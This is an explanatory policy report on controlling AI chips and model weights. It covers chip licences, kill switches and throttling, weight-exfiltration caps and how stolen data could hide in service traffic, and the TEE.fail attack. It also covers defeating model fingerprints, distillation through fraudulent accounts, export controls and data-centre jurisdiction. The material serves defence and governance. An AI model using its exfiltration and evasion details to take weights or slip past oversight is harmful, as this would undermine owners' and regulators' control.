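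Requiring every signature also makes delays more likely. Suppose five governments each independently fail to answer 1 per cent of requests. If all five must sign, about 5 per cent of runs will wait. If three signatures are enough, only about one run in 100,000 will wait, but a thief would need to steal three keys instead of five.

The chips also have to recognise a large run even if the developer splits it up, so approval would need to be combined with a reliable count of the operations behind each model. No prototype of such a system exists, according to Ansari, and nobody has settled who should sign or what happens when a signer doesn't reply.

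A government that can make its own chips could also leave the agreement by making chips without the feature. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement is stable if three conditions hold. A government that broke it would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the AI race, governments see at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe without coordination, and they value winning at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. The last condition is hard to meet for a government that hopes for a decisive military advantage.

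### What exists and what needs research

Ansari grades 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on how close they are to use. Most of those that would stop a chip remotely still need research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report large training runs | Deployable now | Relies on honest reports |
| Attestation with existing security features | Near-term | Weak against governments that hold the chips |
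| Licences enforced by the chip | Needs research | Nobody has shown that they resist determined attackers |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research | New chips take years to design and make |
| FlexHEGs | Needs research | Strong enclosures and reliable rule-checking |
| Remote disablement | Needs research; politically speculative | Objections from countries that import chips |
| Approval by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

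Some of the parts needed for offline licensing are already in use. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 can reject altered or outdated built-in software and has some memory that its owner can't rewrite. In 2024 he estimated that engineers could build a first version in three months and a more robust one in six. More than two years later, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals.

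Limited secure memory on the H100 could force the issuer to use long licences. Petrie guesses that the memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with monthly ones. He suggests that a chip without enough secure memory could instead require new permission every time it starts.

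### Owners who can take the chip apart

A chip's owner has unlimited time to try to tamper with it. Petrie accepts that offline licensing on existing chips would be open to physical attack, although the attack might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. His later design spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. Even 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for protection against known attacks.

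Banks and others have used enclosures for decades to protect the processors that hold secret keys. AI chips give off far more heat than those processors, up to 1,200 watts for a B200, and an enclosure has to let that heat escape while still keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne think that governments can probably break the best existing enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per chip.

The cost per chip determines whether an attack is worthwhile. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. At $3,000 a chip, unlocking 10,000 would cost $30 million. At $100,000 a chip, more than three times the price of an H100, it would use up the whole budget.

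For governments, Ansari proposes a lower standard, where tampering only has to leave evidence inspectors can find. This should work against a government that wants to cheat in secret, but it does not help against one that expels the inspectors and breaks the locks openly, because the chips then have to disable themselves before anyone can unlock them.

### Stolen keys and lost connections

Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can write unlimited licences. In Petrie's later design the public key is part of the chip's circuits, so the issuer can't replace it after a theft. He would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and by requiring several independent parties to sign. Destroying the keys would be just as serious, since every chip would stop for good when its licence ran out. Keeping backups in several places reduces that danger but increases the risk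 of theft.

A lost connection can stop lawful work. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications or use another route, such as a satellite link. This weakens the issuer's control, because a licence that lets honest operators work through a three-day outage also lets a seized cluster run for three days. In that time, 10,000 chips could do about a tenth of the computation needed to reach the European threshold. A power cut is worse for honest operators than a lost connection, because the chips lose their allowance and need new licences before they can restart.

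Slowing chips down would be less disruptive than stopping them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or run at reduced capacity when their licence expires. Ma and colleagues simulated restricting the memory system of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, while it ran AI models. Cutting some memory resources to an eighth reduced the chip's performance by up to 80 per cent and required very little additional circuitry. Their main worry is an AI system that misbehaves while in use, and slowing it would give people time to investigate. Slowing chips is less effective against a thief who is willing to wait. At a fifth of their normal speed, 10,000 chips could still reach 10^25 operations in about five months. At 1 per cent, the level in a RAND proposal that Ansari cites, they would need about eight years.

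### An issuer that abuses its power

A government that issued all the licences could shut down another country's AI industry during a trade dispute. China has already said it suspects that Nvidia's chips can be disabled remotely. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, and notes that even the IAEA cannot remotely switch off a country's reactors. Many governments would probably refuse chips that gave Washington this power if they had a good alternative. The pending Chip Security Act avoids the issue by not requiring a kill switch.

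Requiring signatures from several governments would make it harder for one of them to cut off a rival, but a government that feared the whole group would still object. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a baseline set of permissions that no issuer can withdraw. After its licence expired, a chip could still work in a small cluster or run a model that the authorities had approved as safe. This would protect hospitals and small companies from arbitrary decisions by an issuer. However, an approved model might later prove dangerous, and the authorities could not reliably correct this or any other mistake in the baseline because owners could refuse the update.

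A more modest option is to have the guarantee processors only verify what chips have done, without any power to stop them. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement. Governments would find verification alone easier to accept, but would then have to rely on penalties to stop a violation.

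### Chips already sold without the feature

Some existing chips could receive offline licensing through a software update, but their owners would have to install it. A government can order owners in its own territory to do so. For owners elsewhere, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, though neither incentive would sway smugglers.

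New hardware would take much longer to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the work began in January 2027, that period would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Even then, the older chips could be used to train less advanced models, which could still be dangerous.

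Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China, which gives an idea of how much computing power a new licence system would miss. The chips presumably have many owners, but at the speed assumed above they could together do 10^25 operations in about 11 hours.

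## Keeping model weights in known places, and what remains after a leak

Expiring licences can disable stolen chips, but they can't recover stolen model weights, which the thief can run on older chips that need no licence. A single unobserved copy ends the owner's exclusive control, and the owner may never learn of it.

### Why inspections suit weights badly

If an operator has a list of its 100,000 chips, an inspector can count them all to confirm that none is missing, or rely on a random sample. Nobody can list all the places where a copy of a stolen model might be, such as a drive in somebody's desk. An inspector who searches 100 data centres and finds no copy therefore knows only that none was visible at those sites on those days.

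Theft can also be fast. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, a one-terabyte model (10^12 weights at one byte each, or 8 × 10^12 bits) can be copied out in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If inspectors come at random twelve times a year, the chance of a visit during those 2.2 hours is about 0.3 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 32 random visits a day.

Owners have to make model weights hard to reach and slow to copy out, so that a theft takes long enough for occasional checks to detect it.

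### Few sites, locked files and two signatures

The simplest precaution is to keep few copies. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), the standard work on the subject, recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. But researchers sometimes still have weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

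Commercial pressure pushes developers to use more sites, because customers want fast answers and many governments want the computing done on their own soil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also warned that models sent abroad could be stolen even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country.

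Encryption lets an owner store model weights in several places while limiting where anyone can use them. The owner keeps the key on a separate server, so a thief who copies the encrypted file from the disk can't use it without also getting the key. When a machine needs to load the model, its chips sign an attestation of their identity and the software they are running. The key server checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list. If both pass, it sends the key in a form that only this machine can open. The machine then decrypts the weights inside a protected area (a trusted execution environment), which should keep out even the machine's own administrator.

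The key server also records every key release, and an inspector can compare this record with the list of approved machines. The owner can require a machine to attest again every day, but this helps only if the machine erases the old key and the decrypted weights, and a machine whose protection has failed can keep both.

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use for attestation and showed that forged attestations could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it matters most when the owner distrusts whoever runs the building. Scher and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

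Two-person access, which requires two employees to approve any copy of the weights, reduces the risk of theft by insiders. Suppose 100 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance of at least one thief is about 9.5 per cent. Under two-person access, a thief needs an accomplice, and the chance of at least two thieves is about 0.5 per cent. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee may well try to recruit a second, so the real gain is smaller. The rule also fails if a single administrator can switch it off, or if an intruder can steal two people's passwords.

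### Capping the data that can leave

A cap on outgoing data makes large models slow to steal. At 1 gigabyte a day, a terabyte takes 1,000 days to copy out, which is long enough for occasional inspections to become useful again. The last column of the table assumes twelve random visits a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of noticing a theft in progress.

| Route out | Time to remove the model | Chance that visits expose the theft in time |
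|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second, no cap | 2.2 hours | 0.03% |
| Hidden in 1% of a busy service's answers | 14 days | 5% |
| Cap of 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 28% |
| Cap of 1 gigabyte a day, weights compressed to half size | 500 days | 81% |
| Cap of 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 96% |

Compression weakens the cap because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the file, usually with a modest loss of quality. The model that leaked from the French developer Mistral in January 2024 was a compressed version of this kind, and many people ran it. A thief with access to several sites can also take a different part of the model from each. With five sites, each capped at 1 gigabyte a day, the thief could take the whole model in 200 days, so the owner should set the cap for all sites combined.

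Ordinary traffic is a greater problem. A cap of one gigabyte a day allows about 250 million tokens of text, at four bytes each. One chip producing 2,000 tokens a second would use more than two-thirds of that. A service with 10,000 such chips sends out about 6.9 terabytes a day, so it could not operate under the cap. An intruder who could alter the service's answers slightly, and hide stolen data in 1 per cent of the traffic, would have the whole model in about two weeks.

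An owner could set a strict cap where staff train and store models, and a looser one where the finished model serves customers. But the serving machines also hold the weights, so the looser cap limits how fast a released model can leave. Recording the traffic and rerunning samples of it makes hidden data easier to find, and the gateway device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would allow this. In 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a related method on a model with 30 billion weights and reported that it cut the room for hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. On the 10,000-chip service, 0.5 per cent of the traffic would still be about 35 gigabytes a day, enough to remove a terabyte in a month.

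An employee can carry out a drive however tightly network traffic is capped, so the owner also needs locked racks, searches at the door and machines that block writing to portable storage.

### RAND's five levels and what laboratories claim

How much protection an owner needs depends on who might attack. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 ways to steal weights. Nevo and colleagues estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5).

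| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
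| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The budgets describe the attackers of 2024. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, ten people with $1 million may now be able to do what the report attributed only to a larger team, and a defence that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer do so.

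Companies have made claims about their security, but rarely in RAND's terms. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place for its model Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. The standard it claimed to meet did not cover attacks by states or sophisticated insiders. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had isolated some of its technology from the internet and blocked outgoing connections unless staff had approved them. A month later xAI said its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

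Outsiders have confirmed much less. None of these three claims came with a published independent test of whether someone could steal the weights. The FAR.AI speaker could only give a personal estimate of the industry's level, because the companies do not publish it. Commercial security certificates are useful evidence that an auditor has examined a company's procedures, but they don't show that those procedures would stop a foreign intelligence service.

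Nobody credibly claims to have reached SL5. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment that companies could not yet reach this level and would probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo's essay proposes a national effort to get there. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the goal into requirements for data centres, and is meant to provide rules that developers can update and that don't slow research too much. It is still in its first revision, and a data centre that meets it is some way off.

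Even perfect security for weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. An owner can isolate weights because they are a file, but an employee can pass on some insights in a short conversation. A rival with the insights and enough chips could train a similar model without copying the weights.

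### Recognising a stolen model

If a copy leaks, the owner may want to prove where it came from. One way is to plant a fingerprint during training by teaching the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. The owner can later put those questions to a suspect model over the internet, without seeing its weights. If an unrelated model had a 1 per cent chance of giving each answer, the chance of five matches out of five would be one in ten billion.

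Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 such fingerprints in a model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse. Many of them survived ordinary further training. With so many available, a developer could give each cloud partner a differently marked copy and, if a copy leaked, identify which partner it came from.

A thief who expects fingerprints can try to defeat them. Later in 2025, Nasery and other colleagues attacked ten published fingerprinting schemes and beat all of them while keeping the models useful. For example, whoever runs the stolen model can filter out suspicious questions or change answers that look odd. Fingerprints therefore work well for catching careless copying but are much weaker against a skilled thief.

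An investigator who has both the original weights and a suspected copy can compare them directly. Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, found that further training barely changes the direction of a model's weights when they are treated as one long vector. A thief can change this direction without changing the model's behavior by reordering the weights, so *HuRef* compares quantities that reordering leaves unchanged.

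A dispute in July 2025 showed how hard such evidence is to interpret. An anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied copying Qwen 2.5. Critics replied that models with no common origin can also score highly on this measure. Without a known rate of false matches, a correlation of 0.927 proves little.

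All these methods require a suspect model to test. Nobody can query a model stored on an unplugged drive, and a government that runs a stolen model on a closed network will not let outsiders test it.

### Lawsuits and orders to delete

The owner of stolen weights can sue under trade-secret law if it can identify the thief and took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. American courts can award damages, forbid use of the secret and, in extreme cases, have officials seize the copy before the defendant knows about the suit. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had begun uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, so the information had been outside Google's control for about a year and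 a half when the company discovered the uploads in December 2023.

Courts can do little once a file has spread. In early 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent removal requests to websites but could do nothing about copies already on private computers.

Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained facial recognition on customers' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had to confirm in writing that it had deleted the models. Such an order relies on the company's honesty and its fear of being caught, because investigators can confirm that a file is gone from one server but cannot rule out a backup elsewhere.

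Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed a way to prove deletion on a single device. An inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for proof that the device has stored all of it. If the inspector knows the memory's true size, the old contents must be gone, since there is no room for them. For a large data centre, this would mean overwriting an enormous amount of storage, and it would not detect a drive that the operator had hidden beforehand.

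Deletion orders and fingerprints are more useful together. A company that keeps a model after swearing to delete it risks getting caught each time it offers the model to customers, because one of them may ask the secret questions that reveal the fingerprint. This risk may deter a business that needs customers, but it would do little to deter an army that wants the model for its own use.

### Denying the holder enough chips

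Running a stolen model takes chips, so governments may try to keep whoever holds it from getting them. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can barely hold a one-terabyte model. Two standard servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running it. If the thief compresses the weights to half size, one server is enough.

No export control can reliably keep 16 chips from a determined buyer. The American threshold for serving Chinese companies is about 760 H100s, so a thief could rent 47 sets of 16 from one data centre and stay below the threshold. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips already smuggled into China could run more than 41,000 copies of the model at once.

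Denying chips to someone who holds leaked weights limits how much they can do with the model. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 16 chips produce about 2.8 billion tokens a day, which is plenty for a team of hackers but far too little for a national AI service. Improving the model through further training would also take more chips. Chip controls therefore still help somewhat after a leak when the danger grows with the scale of use, but they help very little when a few answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, are enough to do harm.

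### Deliberate release

Developers have published many model weights, and Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they lose control of the weights at the moment of publication. As with a leak, anyone may hold a copy and nobody can recall it. But people who download published weights have permission, so the owner cannot claim theft and can enforce only the terms of the licence, if there are any.

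Openly released models are now a major part of the market, especially in China. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by July 2026. That month the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its full weights within eleven days. A government can still influence who has the chips to run such models well, but it would be pointless to count or lock up the copies.

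### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model has different weights but some of the same abilities. Many developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice is controversial only when a rival does it against the owner's terms of use.

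In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature* that September and said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages it had used might contain some. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, adding that DeepSeek was using new ways to disguise its access.

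Anthropic made the most detailed accusation later that month. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and no outsider has published a check of them. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem. It is well placed to know how many questions it received, but less well placed to know how much the answers helped. For DeepSeek in particular, 150,000 exchanges is small compared with everything else that goes into training a leading model.

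Measures that guard weights do little against distillation. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would come to about 64 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the one-terabyte model, and would leave the developer's servers as ordinary customer traffic. Unlike questions put to a stolen copy, every question used for distillation passes through those servers, where the developer can monitor it. The developer can still miss the copying, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic looked for accounts that acted together. Closing such accounts stops further copying but does not recover the answers already sent.

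### The export control that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the list of goods and technology that may need a licence, under a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), it would have been the first export control on model weights. The law firm Hogan Lovells, writing on JD Supra, quotes the entry as covering the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, which is ten times the European Union's threshold. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the entry did not cover smaller models or any model with published weights.

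An American company would have needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere in the world, unless an exception applied. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, describes an exception for companies headquartered in a list of allied and partner countries. For companies headquartered elsewhere, BIS would normally have refused a licence, according to Mondaq. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on American chips, so a developer could not avoid it simply by training in another country.

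Cloud companies would also have had to watch for customers who might export model weights. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, includes a new red flag for providers that help certain foreign companies train a covered model, because the customer might take the finished weights to its home country and the provider could share responsibility. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if necessary, to apply for a licence.

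The licence requirement would have been useful mainly for making honest companies secure their copies abroad, since thieves would not apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted the most advanced American models to be stored outside the country only under strict security.

The text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Mondaq pointed out that officials could have revived the control on weights without notice. The November 2026 rule ended that possibility. Holland & Knight report that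 it removed both 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. Morrison Foerster note that it kept the corresponding provision for chips made abroad.

### What the removal of 4E091 leaves

No American rule now requires a licence for weights just because a model is very powerful, though general restrictions on sanctioned buyers and military uses can still apply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving someone access to the weights themselves probably counts as releasing technology, which export law covers.

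Some chip licences also contain a promise about weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set new terms in January for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to Mondaq, these include a commitment by cloud companies that receive the chips not to transfer weights trained on them. The promise is sensible but hard to check, because a transfer takes only hours and doesn't involve moving any chips.

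The government can also restrict individual models by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June.

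Such letters normally concern dealings with particular customers, and Just Security, a website on national security law, called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). WilmerHale notes that the November rule adds another power to impose licence requirements by letter, although the rule is about chips.

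The legal basis for the June order was doubtful because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, only answers to their questions. According to the Harvard Law Review, the government will probably argue that access amounts to release, since a user could distil the model. But BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program also does not count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the code. The argument against the government is stronger under the existing rules. Reviving 4E091 would not obviously have helped the government, because that entry covered the weights and not the answers.

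Whether or not the order was legal, it took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers where it could refuse users. If somebody had already copied the weights, the order would still have cut off Anthropic's paying customers, but whoever had the copy could have kept using the models.

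## Who controls a data centre or model when states and firms disagree

The US government was able to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026 because one company ran them and obeyed one government. A large data centre usually involves several companies and governments, which may want different things.

### Seven parties at one site

Three governments have legal claims over the Narvik site in Norway, which the British company Nscale owns and Microsoft will rent from 2027, with OpenAI as a likely user. Norway can give orders to anyone on its territory. Britain can give orders to Nscale, and the United States to Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, even about what they do abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that such a claim does not automatically give a government control of the site. Control depends on whether the government can enforce its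 orders, whether the companies cooperate and what the governments have agreed with each other.

The table sets out what each party could probably do once the chips are running.

| Party | Observe | Keep a user out | Stop work under way | Prove to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (host state) | Power use, the building, records it can demand | Change the law or the site's permits | Send police or cut the power, within hours | That the chips are there and drawing power |
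| Britain (operator's home state) | Records it can order from Nscale | Order Nscale to refuse a customer | Only if Nscale's staff obey | What Nscale's records show |
| United States (chip maker's home state, also the tenant's and developer's) | Export paperwork; records it can order from Microsoft and OpenAI | Refuse licences for more chips; order either company to refuse a user | Only if Microsoft or OpenAI obeys | Which chips the exporter declared, and for whom |
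| Nvidia (chip maker) | Condition and rough location, if its monitoring software is running | Refuse to sell, before delivery | No direct means; it can withhold repairs and updates | A chip's identity, by attestation |
| Nscale (operator) | Power, traffic and hours of use | Refuse a tenant, if the contract allows | Cut power or network, within minutes | Little, unless outsiders trust its logs |
| Microsoft (tenant) | Which customers use which chips, and how hard | Refuse a customer | Close an account, within minutes | Little, unless outsiders trust its logs |
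| OpenAI (model's developer) | Its own programs, data and users | Refuse its own users | Stop its own jobs | What it ran, if inspectors can rerun samples |

Norway has the surest way to stop the site, because it can cut the power without any company's help. But that would stop every customer, whereas Microsoft could close a single offender's account. Microsoft can also see fairly well how hard its customers use the chips. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), chip makers generally supply monitoring tools that show which parts of a chip are active, whether they are running at full capacity and how much data moves in and out of memory. Microsoft could tell from these readings that a customer was working thousands of chips hard, but not what the work was for.

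TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* uses a distinction from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who argue that whoever holds a hub in a network gains two separate powers, to observe everything that passes through it and to cut somebody off. At Narvik, Microsoft would have a good deal of both, while the American government would have them only through Microsoft and OpenAI.

Suppose the US government ordered Microsoft to stop serving a Norwegian ministry, and Norway ordered it to continue. Norwegian police could take over the data centre and its 30,000 chips within a day. But if the American companies had encrypted their models and kept the keys abroad, the ministry's service would still be down. Norway could run a published model on the chips instead, probably for years.

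### The study of 775 data centre projects

Richardson and colleagues studied how often a foreign government has power over a data centre through the company that runs it. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, the same question about each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They then checked the sources. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with a total investment of $360 billion. Chip counts are public for few projects, so the study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power.

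| Who operates the data centre | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Company from the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run fairly few of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. The biggest uncertainty is the 36 per cent of investment with no known operator. Depending on how much of that US companies run, their share of total investment could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent. They account for about 75 per cent of investment in projects whose operator is known.

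According to the study, foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the investment. That figure combines American companies' 48 per cent with Chinese companies' 5 per cent, but most of the Chinese share is in projects inside China. Counting only the roughly 1 per cent in projects that Chinese companies run abroad, the foreign share is about 49 per cent.

Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's capacity falls under American jurisdiction by taking a market researcher's figure that 54 per cent is inside the United States and adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. The result is 76 per cent, or 80 per cent if they use the share for AI projects instead. The calculation is rough, and the true figure could be lower, because a dollar buys different amounts of computing power in different countries, some of the projects may never open, and public information about Chinese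 data centres is poor.

A different starting point gives a similar answer for AI. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), puts 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere. If US companies run all of the computing power in the United States, none in China and 56 per cent of the rest, they run about 81 per cent of the world total. This agreement only partly supports the result, because both calculations use the same 56 per cent figure.

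The operator is also not always obvious. The study counts a company as the operator if it either runs the site or provides cloud services from it. At Narvik, Nscale runs the site and Microsoft may provide cloud services from it, so the same chips could count as British or American. Richardson and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, but they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the deals that now matter most.

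Even so, the study makes a good case that operators give the United States leverage that export licences do not. A licence applies before chips are delivered, while an order to an operator can affect chips that have been running for years. Export controls on chips cover more projects, since every AI project whose chips are known used American designs. Richardson and colleagues rank operators second to export controls. They expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries before acting through operators, which seems right because an American company's staff in Norway also have to obey Norwegian law.

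### Four definitions of sovereign computing

Many governments now pay for "sovereign" data centres so that they depend less on foreign powers. Governments define "sovereign" differently, so the same site can meet one definition but not another.

| What makes computing sovereign | Result at Narvik, for Norway |
|---|---|
| The chips are on national territory | Passes |
| A domestic company runs them | Fails: Nscale is British and Microsoft American |
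| The chips are a domestic design | Fails: Nvidia is American |
| Essential services keep running if a foreign supplier withdraws | Depends on staff, spare parts and a model that Norway can run itself |

Location is the easiest test to apply. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a University of Oxford census of nine large cloud providers, which found AI chips in 132 of their 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres). Of those 132 regions, spread across 33 countries, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met the researchers' higher standard of full sovereignty, which requires a domestic owner as well as a domestic site. The census leaves out smaller local providers, so it may underrate countries that have them.

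A test based on the origin of the chips is even harder to pass, since most of the chips in the census came from Nvidia. If the test also covered manufacturing, even the United States would do badly, because Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips.

Song and colleagues reject complete self-sufficiency as too expensive for almost every country. They define sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices, including having a fallback if foreign access ends. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which means identifying what a country depends on at each level, finding several suppliers and making it easy to switch between them. These are sensible aims for a country that cannot build its own chips, but they leave the foreign supplier's power in place. The United Arab Emirates, for example, gets American computing power in return for accepting export controls and limits on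 its work with China.

A government can have full legal authority and little practical control. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* gives the example of the nineteenth-century Ottoman Empire, whose rulers held legal title to their territory while foreign creditors managed their customs revenue. The example comes from political scientist Stephen Krasner, who distinguished several kinds of sovereignty. Yew and colleagues apply his categories to AI and warn that companies selling "sovereign" products can define the word to suit themselves. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control over computing, data and models, but often change the form of a country's dependence.

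The ability to keep running is the most useful of the four tests because it concerns what a foreign supplier could stop. That depends on what the supplier provides. If a ministry uses a model over the internet, the developer can end the service the same day. If the ministry has its own chips and a published model, a supplier that withdraws can only stop sending updates and replacements. If 5 per cent of the working chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 77 per cent would still work after five years. A government can also test its ability to keep running in advance, by disconnecting the foreign supplier for a day and seeing what stops.

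### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within American export limits. At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator said it had met the company over "serious security issues". According to the report that Schneier quotes, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The report doesn't name the experts or give any technical evidence.

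The suspicion had some basis, since members of the US Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier. The bill would require location checks on future exports, but it is not evidence that the chips already had them.

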